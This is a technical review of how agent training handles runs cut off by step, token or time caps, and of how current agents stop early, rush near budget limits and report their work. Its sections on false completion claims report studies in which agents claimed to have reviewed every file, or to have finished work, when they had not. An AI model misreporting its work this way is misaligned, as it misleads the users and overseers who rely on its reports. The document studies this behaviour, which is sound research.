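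A decisive experiment would train two versions of the same model, one with a supervised stage and one without, on the same tasks under the same caps. For each version, it would compare five treatments of cut-off runs: zero reward, masking them but keeping them in the group average, masking them and leaving them out of it, full credit for a passing patch, and half credit for a passing patch. It would need several random seeds, because reward collapse can come early or late by chance. Training reward alone wouldn't be enough to compare the treatments, because half credit changes its scale. The researchers would have to track how many runs hit each cap, how accurate the submitted patches were, and how many unsubmitted patches worked. They would also need to test every agent at the training cap and at a larger one.

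### In the group average but out of the loss

Several teams that train search agents mask cut-off runs but keep the runs' rewards in the group average, a compromise also used when training on single responses.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a web-research agent limited to eight turns. Between 10% and 15% of the agent's runs exceed the turn or token cap and never produce a valid answer. Each of these runs gets a reward of −0.2, which is lower than the 0 given for a wrong answer in the right format.

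Suppose 14 of the 16 runs in a group finish. Half of those score 1.2 (1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the format), and the other half are wrong and score 0. The finished runs average 0.6, but the two cut-off runs pull the group average down to 0.5. Before scaling, each finished run's advantage is therefore 0.1 higher than it would be without the cut-off runs. The update favours finishing, although it never directly discourages the steps that led to a cap.

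Zeng and colleagues also trained a version that counted unfinished runs as negative examples, and it scored lower on all four measures.

| Benchmark | Masked | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| WebWalkerQA (browsing websites) | 0.474 | 0.432 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0.510 | 0.497 |

The differences are small but all in the same direction. The alternative was harsh because it scored running out of turns lower than a wrong guess, and scoring such runs zero might have done less damage.

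The mask covers only runs that a limit cut off. If the agent writes a malformed tool call, Zeng's team ends the run at once, gives it a reward of −0.2 and keeps it in the training update. Earlier, they had let the agent see the error message and continue. With their smaller model, this caused a surge in malformed calls after about 40 training steps and crashed the training.

*VSearcher* includes runs in the group average but excludes them from the loss if they exceed the length limit or the 30-call cap, time out or hit an unexpected error. A crashed run can therefore shift the advantages of the other seven runs in its group, even though it contains no information about how well the agent was doing. The paper doesn't test this choice separately.

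How the trainer averages over runs also matters when many of them hit the cap. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains an agent to search long videos for clues, divides the update by the number of runs that finished. If two of eight finish, each gets a weight of one half instead of one eighth. The agent therefore learns tasks on which most runs fail to finish from a few heavily weighted examples. If no run finishes, the divisor would be zero. *ScienceIDE*, which caps its agent at 50 turns, sets the divisor for a whole batch to at least one, so a batch with no finished runs produces no update.

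### Masking runs without a final answer

Agents that work with images often have much tighter step caps. In *IMAgent*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) train an agent to answer questions about several images at once. The agent can zoom in on part of an image or look at a whole image again, up to five times. They mask a run if it exceeds this limit or 20,480 tokens of text, or if it fails to produce a final answer for any other reason.

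In an ablation with a seven-billion-parameter model, the mask raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.5% on V\*, a test of finding small details in a single image, and from 46.2% to 49.2% on the team's own multi-image test. Scores on five of the other six benchmarks rose by between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the score on the sixth fell slightly.

Dong and colleagues conclude that penalizing unfinished runs had discouraged the long interactions that multi-image questions need. Their own usage figures make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. The trained agent averaged 1.7 tool calls on the multi-image test and exactly one on V\*, where the mask helped most, so it had little need for protection against a cap of five calls. Dong and colleagues also note that overlong outputs usually come from repetition, so the mask may have helped mainly by keeping noisy, repetitive text out of the update,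 as it did for single responses with a generous cap.

If training masks every run without an answer, it also masks runs that ended early because the agent made a mistake. Those runs didn't need more time, and masking them removes a penalty that could have taught the agent to answer.

### Asking for an answer at the cap

When *SWE-Master* forces a submission, it takes whatever the agent has written so far, without any decision by the agent. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the agent answer. Its agent inspects images over several turns, and the prompt states how many turns it has. If the agent requests another tool call on the last turn, the trainer discards the request, adds a message that the budget is exhausted and tells the agent to give its best answer. That answer earns the normal reward, and the run stays in the update.

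The objection to rewarding accidental successes is weak here, because the agent chooses its answer knowing that the run is over. It also has less reason to guess early in case it hits the cap, since it will always get a chance to answer. The method suits tasks that end in a short answer, but a coding agent forced to submit halfway through an edit may have nothing usable.

Liang's team compared their agent with Mini-o3, an earlier visual agent trained with masking. On the medium-difficulty part of VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, *AdaTurn* scored 47.6% and Mini-o3 scored 36.7% when both had four turns. With 32 turns, the scores were 51.0% and 50.4%. *AdaTurn*'s lead was therefore almost entirely at the four-turn cap, and the agent could still use more turns after training on forced answers.

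The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forced answer, because *AdaTurn* also trained with varying budgets and stated them in the prompt. Its agent loop blocks tool calls on the last turn and prompts the model to answer, whereas Mini-o3 could run out of turns without answering. Some of the 11-point gap may come from that rule rather than from what the model learned.

How well forced submission prepares an agent for real use depends on what happens to unfinished work once the agent is deployed. In the coding setup of *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), for example, any work not submitted before the step limit is lost, so an agent trained with forced submissions would face a stricter rule there than in training.

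### Partial credit and restarts

The *T1* trainer grades cut-off runs the same way as finished ones. When the task ends or the agent reaches a limit, a program checks the state of the system against a list of conditions, and the reward depends on how many are met. An unfinished run therefore earns credit for what it achieved, with no penalty for failing to declare the task finished. An earlier attempt with a reward of 1 or 0 never beat the supervised model it started from. The version with partial credit raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%, although other parts of the training had also changed.

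Intermediate rewards may also reduce the number of runs that reach a cap. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards coding agents for milestones on the way to a fix. Runs grew longer under all four reward schemes it compared, mainly because hard tasks got more retries later in training. Run length grew most when only the final outcome was rewarded, and under that scheme the share of runs that finished within the budget dropped at one point.

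Changing the tools can also help. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the teacher model rewrote the coding agent's tools so that each call returned less text, which left more context for later steps. It also replaced error-prone editing commands. The first set of changes raised the pass rate by a relative 13.7%.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) restarts long searches before they use up the whole budget. If a search agent has written a set number of tokens without answering, the trainer abandons the current line of search and restarts the agent from the original question, up to a maximum number of resets. This keeps a stuck search from using the rest of the budget, but a reset based on length can also discard a search that was close to an answer.

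The table compares the main treatments of cut-off runs.

| Method | What counts as cut off | Reward for a cut-off run | Masked? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, *DeepSWE* | Context cap, step cap, 20-minute timeout | None | Yes | Prevented or delayed reward collapse with Qwen3-14B |
| Song and colleagues, *SWE-Master* | Step cap, token cap, 90-minute timeout | Half the test result of the current patch | No | Reward rose steadily; with masking it collapsed |
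| Zeng and colleagues, *SynPlanResearch-R1* | Turn or token cap | −0.2, in the group average only | Yes | Scores 0.013 to 0.042 higher than when cut-off runs counted as failures |
| Zhang and colleagues, *VSearcher* | Length, 30 tool calls, 2.5-hour timeout, errors | In the group average only | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Dong and colleagues, *IMAgent* | Five tool calls, length, no final answer | None | Yes | 88.5% against 84.3% on V\*; 49.2% against 46.2% on multi-image questions |
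| Liang and colleagues, *AdaTurn* | A tool request on the last turn | Normal reward for a forced answer | No | 47.6% against 36.7% for Mini-o3 with four turns; nearly equal with 32 |
| Yang and colleagues, *T1* | The limits set for each task | Credit for each condition met | No | 49.4% to 64.0% for the whole training recipe |

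## Early stopping and false completion claims in current agents

Outsiders can't inspect how most commercial agents were trained, but they can give an agent a task and a budget, record when it stops, and compare its final report with what it did. In several recent studies, agents often stopped with much of their budget unused or reported work they hadn't done.

### When agents stop

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two benchmarks that give agents hours to improve a piece of work. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as training a model or speeding up code for graphics processors, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The researchers ran seven models three times on each task and kept the 665 runs with complete records. FrontierSWE, which comes from another team, has 34 software tasks with a cap of 20 hours, and its public data cover 1,517 runs by nine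 models. Both benchmarks score intermediate submissions and keep the best one, so a failed attempt at an improvement takes time but doesn't lower the agent's score.

On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the cap, at a median of 53%. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, so some of these runs could have crashed. But 98.5% of them ended shortly after a graded submission, which suggests that the agent had handed in its work.

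The models differed greatly. The last column of the table gives the points a model gained per task budget of actual working time, excluding the first 5% of the budget.

| Model on AutoLab | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used | Points gained per budget of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 78.6 |
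| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 59.9 |

On a two-hour task, 21% of the budget is about 25 minutes. On FrontierSWE, which includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6, 38% to 100% of runs ended early, depending on the model.

Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, and found that the longer a run had gone without an improvement, the less likely it was to stop. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. If agents stopped because they had run out of improvements, the odds should have risen instead.

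Recent improvement predicts stopping because agents tend to stop just after submitting work. A score can improve only when the agent submits something, so a run that has just improved must also have just submitted. Once the regression included the time since the last submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, while a recent submission still did. The current score didn't predict stopping either. The last submission before a stop set a new best score in only 26% of cases on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs' other submissions.

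An agent may decide to stop first and then tidy up and hand in its work, so stopping soon after a submission doesn't prove that the submission caused the stop. About a fifth of AutoLab submissions had wrap-up wording, and agents stopped soon after 31.2% of these but only 4.6% of the others. The result of a submission also matters somewhat, as AutoLab agents stopped soon after 6.2% of submissions that set a new best and 15.6% of those that repeated the previous score.

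In 86.7% of the final messages from AutoLab agents that stopped, the agent claimed that the work was complete. In 26.4%, it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. It mentioned the time in only 3.4%, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. About 11% of the stops look accidental, because the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so that it never ran, or waited for approval when no user was present.

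### Free and fixed numbers of steps

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that chose when to submit with agents that had to use a fixed number of steps. Its benchmark has three tasks in which an agent experiments to discover hidden rules. In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a grid to work out what five symbols do. In Sequence Exploration, it infers five rules that transform strings of letters, and in the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it infers how an invented organism inherits its traits. The fixed number was 50 steps in the first two tasks and 25 in the third. Only interactions with the environment counted as steps, so taking notes or running Python didn't count.

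The researchers introduced the fixed setting because some of the five models submitted too early and others too late. The change was clearest in Sequence Exploration, where all five models averaged 54 to 99 tool calls with fixed steps, but only 18 to 25 when they chose when to submit.

Stopping sooner didn't always lower the score. Qwen3-235B lost 6.44 points in Sequence Exploration, where its calls fell from 99 to 25, but DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher in the genetics task after cutting its calls from 71 to 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in both Mystery Grid and the genetics task when it could choose when to stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had been too tight. That explanation is doubtful because Gemini made fewer calls without the limit, 72 instead of 79 in Mystery Grid and 33 instead of 69 in the genetics task. However, these totals include calls that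 don't count as steps, so it could still have taken more steps. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### False completion claims

A stop is easier to interpret if the agent's final report is accurate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such reports with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. They tested twelve models, eight of them in their makers' own command-line tools, and analyzed 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if a tool's output included at least one line found only in that file. A separate model compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had read.

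In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. It didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%, and admitted to them in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims but didn't mention the unread files in 66% of its incomplete runs.

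Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior.

Developers' own figures for false claims can be far lower than benchmark results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a classifier that screened training runs for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training environments, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's runs, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. It flagged 0.20% of the earlier Fable 5's runs across that model's full mix of training tasks, whereas Fable 5 made explicit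 false claims in 39 of 100 runs on OverclaimBench. Part of this gap arises because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, but the tasks also differ. In about 4,100 simulated scenarios, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed completion less often than earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims of completed or verified work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as the newer Astra. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor flag misaligned behavior. The monitor flagged minor problems, at severity 1 or 2 on a scale that goes up to 4, in 19.46% of tasks with Sol and 13.62% with Astra. OpenAI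 names overclaiming success as a typical low-severity problem, but the flags also cover other behavior.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions. Of the episodes in which an agent's behavior departed from what the developer wanted, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reports. In one case, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, and the developer's next message was an error caused by a missing database column.

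Some false reports come from agents that did most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated success. In one example, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch. More steps would have helped only if the agent had used them to check the branch.

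Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, nine final reports made claims that the record didn't support. All nine said the work was complete, and in four of them the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

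### Giving up

Agents on AutoLab rarely gave up openly, meaning that they ended a run and said they couldn't finish. Zheng and colleagues classified all but 2.5% of final messages as completion claims or accidental stops, so at most 2.5% could have been open admissions, unless their keyword rules misread some messages. Models in these tests usually presented unfinished work as finished or didn't mention the gaps.

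*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026), a news article, reports a much higher figure for the newer Mythos 5.2, which quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Without the details of those tests, we can't treat this as a general rate of giving up, because the model might have judged the task impossible or refused it for another reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, declined three of the five OverclaimBench reviews because of its security safeguards.

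### Training caps and the rival explanations

Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their training caps. Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's account of training Astra don't state any limits on steps, tokens or time. The studies above therefore show that agents stop early and make false claims, but not why. A cap that scores unfinished runs as failures gives an agent a reason to submit early. Smyth and colleagues say limited budgets might add to the problem, but they didn't test this.

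If training caps caused early stopping, agents should tend to stop near those caps even when given a much larger budget. Nobody outside the companies can check this without knowing the caps. Zheng and colleagues measured when agents stopped as a share of clock time, which is a poor guide to how many turns or tokens they had used. The agents rarely mentioned the time when they stopped, which fits a learned habit better than attention to a deadline, but such a habit could have many sources.

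#### Instructions to be brief

A system prompt that asks for short answers could make an agent stop early and leave out details. If so, the behavior should depend on the harness and fade without the instruction. On AutoLab, all seven models ran in the same harness, so different instructions can't explain why GPT-5.5 typically used 21% of its budget and GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. The models may still have responded differently to the same instructions.

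Brevity doesn't explain explicit false claims, because "I read half of the files" is no longer than "I read all of the files". The OverclaimBench prompts also asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review. Still, a hidden instruction can look like a model's own habit. Smyth and colleagues noticed that Opus 5 didn't seem to hand work to subagents (other agents it can start) unless asked. They cite a user's bug report that Anthropic's Claude Code had added an instruction not to use subagents unless asked, for that model alone.

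#### Short demonstrations

Before reinforcement learning, many models learn to imitate examples of finished work. If most examples are short and end with a confident summary, the model may copy both, and it should then stop early even before reinforcement learning begins. The AutoLab pattern of submitting work, declaring it complete and stopping could come from this imitation or from reinforcement learning that rewards submitted work.

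In the accidental stops, the agent announces a next step and then ends its turn. This makes sense in a conversation, where the user will reply, so these stops may come from examples of chat. A training cap wouldn't obviously produce them.

Demonstrations can also be long. The *SWE-Master* agent imitated long ones, and it used more turns after reinforcement learning than before. Outsiders would need the same before-and-after comparison for closed models, but the studies above don't include one.

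#### Length penalties

Some trainers subtract reward for long responses, as *DAPO* does near its token cap. This penalty should make a model write less on all sorts of tasks, including short ones, and might make it more efficient. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most per hour of work on AutoLab. That measure favors models that stop early, because early progress is usually faster. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all models over the same early part of the budget, Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third. These results are consistent with a length penalty, but also with the models simply being faster.

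A penalty on tokens also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of steps. In Sequence Exploration, Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer calls, and so ran fewer experiments, when it could choose when to stop, but the tokens it wrote per call rose from about 680 to about 1,100.

#### Lenient graders

If graders accept unfinished work that looks finished, training rewards both stopping early and claiming success. False claims should then be most common where a grader can't easily check the work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims its earlier o3 model made about its own actions. This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, because OpenAI could see how the model was trained, but it concerns one older model.

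OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews were misleading. The new training may have been too narrow to carry over to file reviews, or graders may not be the main cause of misleading claims in those reviews.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that agents might come to make false completion claims even if graders make no mistakes. If training tasks are easy enough that an agent always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. That could help explain why Anthropic's classifier flagged so few of Fable 5's training runs while the same model made so many false claims on OverclaimBench, although the two measurements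 use different standards. Tight training caps could contribute by keeping training tasks short, even if the agent never learned to expect a deadline.

#### Trouble with long contexts

An agent may lose track of what it has done as its context fills up, which would make early stops and false claims more common in longer runs. Luo and colleagues found that errors accumulated as agents took more steps and that simply allowing more steps didn't help, which they attribute to overloaded contexts.

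This explanation fits the OverclaimBench results less well. The files fit within every model's context window, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a further experiment with six models, agents had to divide the work among subagents, which spread the reading over several contexts. They covered more files, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common with the Claude models and stayed near 100% with the GPT models. With delegation, however, the main agent may not know exactly what its subagents read.

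#### Correct judgments that more work won't help

Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents stop because they have nothing left to gain. They compared stopped runs with other runs of the same model on the same task that were within 5 points of the stopped run and still working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The comparison may exaggerate what the stopped agents missed, since the runs that continued may have had better ideas left to try.

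The researchers also used the recorded runs to simulate a harness that starts a fresh run whenever an agent quits and keeps the best result. This raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The two models that stopped earliest gained much more on AutoLab, with GPT-5.5 up 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro up 7.3. Restarting in the unused time clearly helped these models, but the simulation doesn't show whether their original runs could have improved if they had continued.

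Agents seem to have some sense of when they are done. When an AutoLab agent claimed to have reached an optimum or a limit, another run of the same model later overtook it in 24% of cases, compared with 46% for other completion claims. Correct judgment therefore probably explains some of the early stops, but not most of the time that GPT-5.5 and Gemini left unused.

The most direct test of whether an agent stopped too early is to tell the same agent to continue after it declares its work complete. Zheng and colleagues cite one case in which the developers of a benchmark called Infrathon did this in three selected runs, and scores rose by 7% to 25%.

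## Rushing near a limit and what agents know about their remaining budget

When they stopped, AutoLab's agents rarely mentioned the time. Other agents have rushed, taking shortcuts or skipping checks, because they expected to run out of budget. Three limits matter here, and they can differ. The *real limit* is the point at which the run will stop. The *stated limit* is the figure the agent receives in its prompt or a tool result. The *believed limit* is the agent's estimate, which shows in what it writes about its budget and when it starts to wrap up.

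According to Anthropic's guide *Task budgets*, a developer using its API can give Claude an advisory token budget for a whole task, separate from the enforced limit, and Claude then receives a running countdown. The guide's sample request sets the budget at 64,000 tokens and the enforced cap at 128,000 output tokens per request. A task can take many requests, so Claude would not be cut off at 64,000.

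The countdown can also be wrong by accident. A new message from the user is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the countdown still subtracts earlier turns that remain in the context. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and 60,000 tokens of earlier work in the context, the countdown would start at about 40,000. It can also be too high. If a developer's own code shortens the history, the server has no record of the tokens the agent used before that, and the countdown returns to the full amount unless the developer supplies the correct remainder.

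### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

The best-known case of rushing comes from Cognition, an AI lab that builds coding agents. The news article *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports what Cognition found about Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon after the model's release in September 2025. According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to be aware of its own context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. As it neared the end of the window, it began to summarize its work without being asked and made quicker decisions to finish.

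Some of this is sensible, because a summary can save work that a cutoff would lose. But Cognition's researchers saw the model take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of context, even with plenty left. They wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Developers call this behavior *context anxiety*.

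Cognition fixed this by switching on a test mode that allowed a million tokens of context, while capping actual use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally and stopped taking shortcuts. The standard window was also 200,000 tokens, so the model had no more room than usual.

Documentation that Anthropic published while Sonnet 4.5 was in service suggests how this could work. At the start of a conversation, the model received a message stating the size of its context window, which was 200,000 tokens in standard use and a million in the test mode. After each tool call, it received another message with the number of tokens used and remaining. If Cognition's agent received these messages, the model would still have read that 800,000 tokens remained when it reached the real limit of 200,000.

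The same documentation makes the model's underestimates of its limit puzzling, because a model that receives an exact count after every tool call has no need to guess. The count may have had little influence on the estimates, or the model may have made them during long stretches of writing between updates.

With this remedy, an agent that reads "800,000 remaining" gets no warning before the cutoff at 200,000, so the harness has to save the agent's work in time. Nolan quotes Cognition as saying that developers now have to plan for when the model will summarize by itself and when they need to step in.

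Cognition's account is a developer's observation of one model, Sonnet 4.5, which it had no part in training, and it doesn't show that training caps caused the behavior. Anthropic, which trained the model, says in its documentation that Claude learns to persist in a task until the very end of its context, which is the opposite of what Cognition saw. The haste could have come from training runs that ended at the context limit with no reward, or from examples in which people or models wrapped up long conversations.

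### Later Claude models

Anthropic met the same problem with agents that build whole applications. Its engineers first relied on *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep going. With Sonnet 4.5, they found that the same agent, continuing from this shortened history, could still wrap up too soon. They had to clear the entire context and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the old one. These resets worked, but they used more tokens and added delay and complexity.

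The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior on its own", and they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behavior was gone when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Neither account reports how often either model showed the behavior.

Opus 4.5 may have stopped rushing because Anthropic trained it differently, or because it no longer received a count of its remaining tokens. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having *context awareness*, the built-in tracking of remaining tokens. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* also lists Sonnet 4.6, but neither page includes Opus 4.5.

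The behavior still occurs in a much later model. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes "rare cases of context-budget concern". In very long sessions, the model sometimes suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. The most common trigger is a visible countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where they can, and otherwise to tell the model it has ample context.

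Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has no separate warning about context budgets, but its recommended instructions for long tasks still tell the model that a long context or session is not a reason to stop. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer available on Anthropic's own platforms.

The advice to hide counts of the remaining context from Fable 5 is in some tension with the task budgets that Anthropic offers for the same model. A developer sets a task budget to make the agent economize and finish with a summary, but a context count can make an agent do the same when it should have kept working.

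### Control tokens in the text

A counter works better if the model has learned to use it. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to follow a token budget stated in the prompt. The system inserts one of eight special tokens into the model's reasoning after each eighth of the budget to mark how much remains. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a marker appears every 250 tokens.

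Training began with about 41,000 worked solutions. The researchers gave each a budget equal to its length rounded up to the next multiple of 50, so a solution of 1,230 tokens got a budget of 1,250. Because the solutions nearly always ended a little before the budget did, the model could learn to stop when it was done instead of padding its answer. Reinforcement learning followed, using GRPO and this reward:

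R = 0.7 · correct + 0.15 · format + 0.15 · max(0, 1 − γ((B − |y|)/B)²)

Here |y| is the length of the response, "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0, and γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. A response that uses half the budget loses about 0.04, while one that overruns by a quarter loses the full 0.15. The reward therefore discourages both overrunning and finishing far too early, but correctness affects it much more than length does. The budget fell in stages from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000, and a last phase mixed all four.

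The stages taught the model to keep to short budgets. The share of its responses that finished within a 2,000-token budget rose from 47.0% after the first stage to 86.8% after the fourth, and accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%. Accuracy with 10,000 tokens rose slightly, from 84.6% to 85.2%.

AIME 2024 is a better test of whether the model can still use a large budget, because its problems need longer reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of three 1.5-billion-parameter models. ThinkPrune is an earlier method that also trains a model to reason within a budget, but without control tokens.

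| Budget in tokens | Original model | ThinkPrune | BudgetThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.80 | 15.22 | 16.25 |
| 4,000 | 23.28 | 22.78 | 23.80 |
| 6,000 | 25.71 | 25.22 | 25.63 |
| 10,000 | 28.88 | 27.80 | 28.90 |

Training on budgets as short as 2,000 tokens did not lower BudgetThinker's score at 10,000 tokens, a larger budget than any used in its reinforcement learning. ThinkPrune scored about a point below the original model, and Wen and colleagues found that it often left much of its budget unused on easier problems and concluded too soon. However, a one-point difference on a small competition set is weak evidence, and the two methods differ in more than BudgetThinker's use of tokens that mark the remaining budget.

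On the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023 problems, BudgetThinker beat the original model by 4.2% on average and ThinkPrune by 5.7%. A version trained without control tokens did worse than the full method, so these markers seem to help. Eight markers at fixed fractions of the budget worked better than one every 250 tokens, which worked better than one every 50.

When a model used up its budget in these tests, the system interrupted it, prompted it for a final answer and allowed 50 more tokens. It could therefore still score, but many agents that reach a cap don't get that chance.

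### Counting tool calls

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave search agents a counter called the *Budget Tracker*, without any training. The agents could search the web and open pages, with a separate budget for each tool. The tracker adds a short guide to the first prompt, recommending how to use the tools at different levels of remaining budget. After every tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool and a reminder to make the best use of the available resources.

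With 100 calls allowed per tool, the tracker raised average accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 9.7% to 10.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

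The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

The plain agent's accuracy stopped improving at a budget of about 100 calls per tool. The agent made 14 searches on average, and only 0.8% of questions took more than 50 calls, so most runs ended too early for a higher cap to help. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent stopped because it believed it had a sufficient answer or was stuck, although its context still had room. With the tracker, accuracy kept rising as the budget increased.

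The tracker also helped when the budget was tight. With ten calls per tool, the agent made only slightly more searches than the plain agent but opened almost twice as many pages. It matched the accuracy the plain agent reached with 100 calls, at about two-thirds of the cost. So in this experiment a visible limit didn't make the agent give up sooner. But the counter came with advice and encouragement, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from the counter's.

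The tracker reports the exact number of calls left after each one, whereas a model can't easily count its own tokens against a budget it read once. This difference may explain why these results differ from the finding of Zavidnyi's team that untrained models largely ignore a token budget in the prompt. Wen's group likewise argues that a model needs continual reminders.

Liu's team then built the counter into a larger system, Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS). The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can widen the search and those that can check a candidate answer. It keeps a branching plan that records what it has tried, including failures, and adjusts how widely it searches based on how many calls remain.

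When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step checks it against each clue and marks the clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. If every clue is satisfied, the system accepts the answer. If some clues remain open and there is enough budget, it continues the same line of search. If a clue is contradicted or the budget is too small to continue that line, it switches to another. Before continuing, it replaces the old history with a summary of findings and failures. The search ends when either tool's budget runs out, and a language model then chooses among the verified answers.

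Liu and colleagues report that BATS is more accurate than competing methods while making fewer tool calls and costing less. A proposed answer doesn't automatically end a BATS run, so the gain comes from both a different stopping rule and what the agent knows about its budget.

### Predicting that a task won't fit

Knowing how much budget is left is useful only if the agent can judge how much it still needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *BAGEN*. They recorded agents working without a budget constraint, then replayed each recording to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, they added a summary of the budget used so far and asked how much more the task would take. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the questions were asked during a replay, the estimates did not add to the original run's usage.

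The tests covered five models and four environments. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, had a cap of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches, had a cap of 3,500 tokens, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, had a cap of 160 turns. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, the agent had to manage money, time and storage space together.

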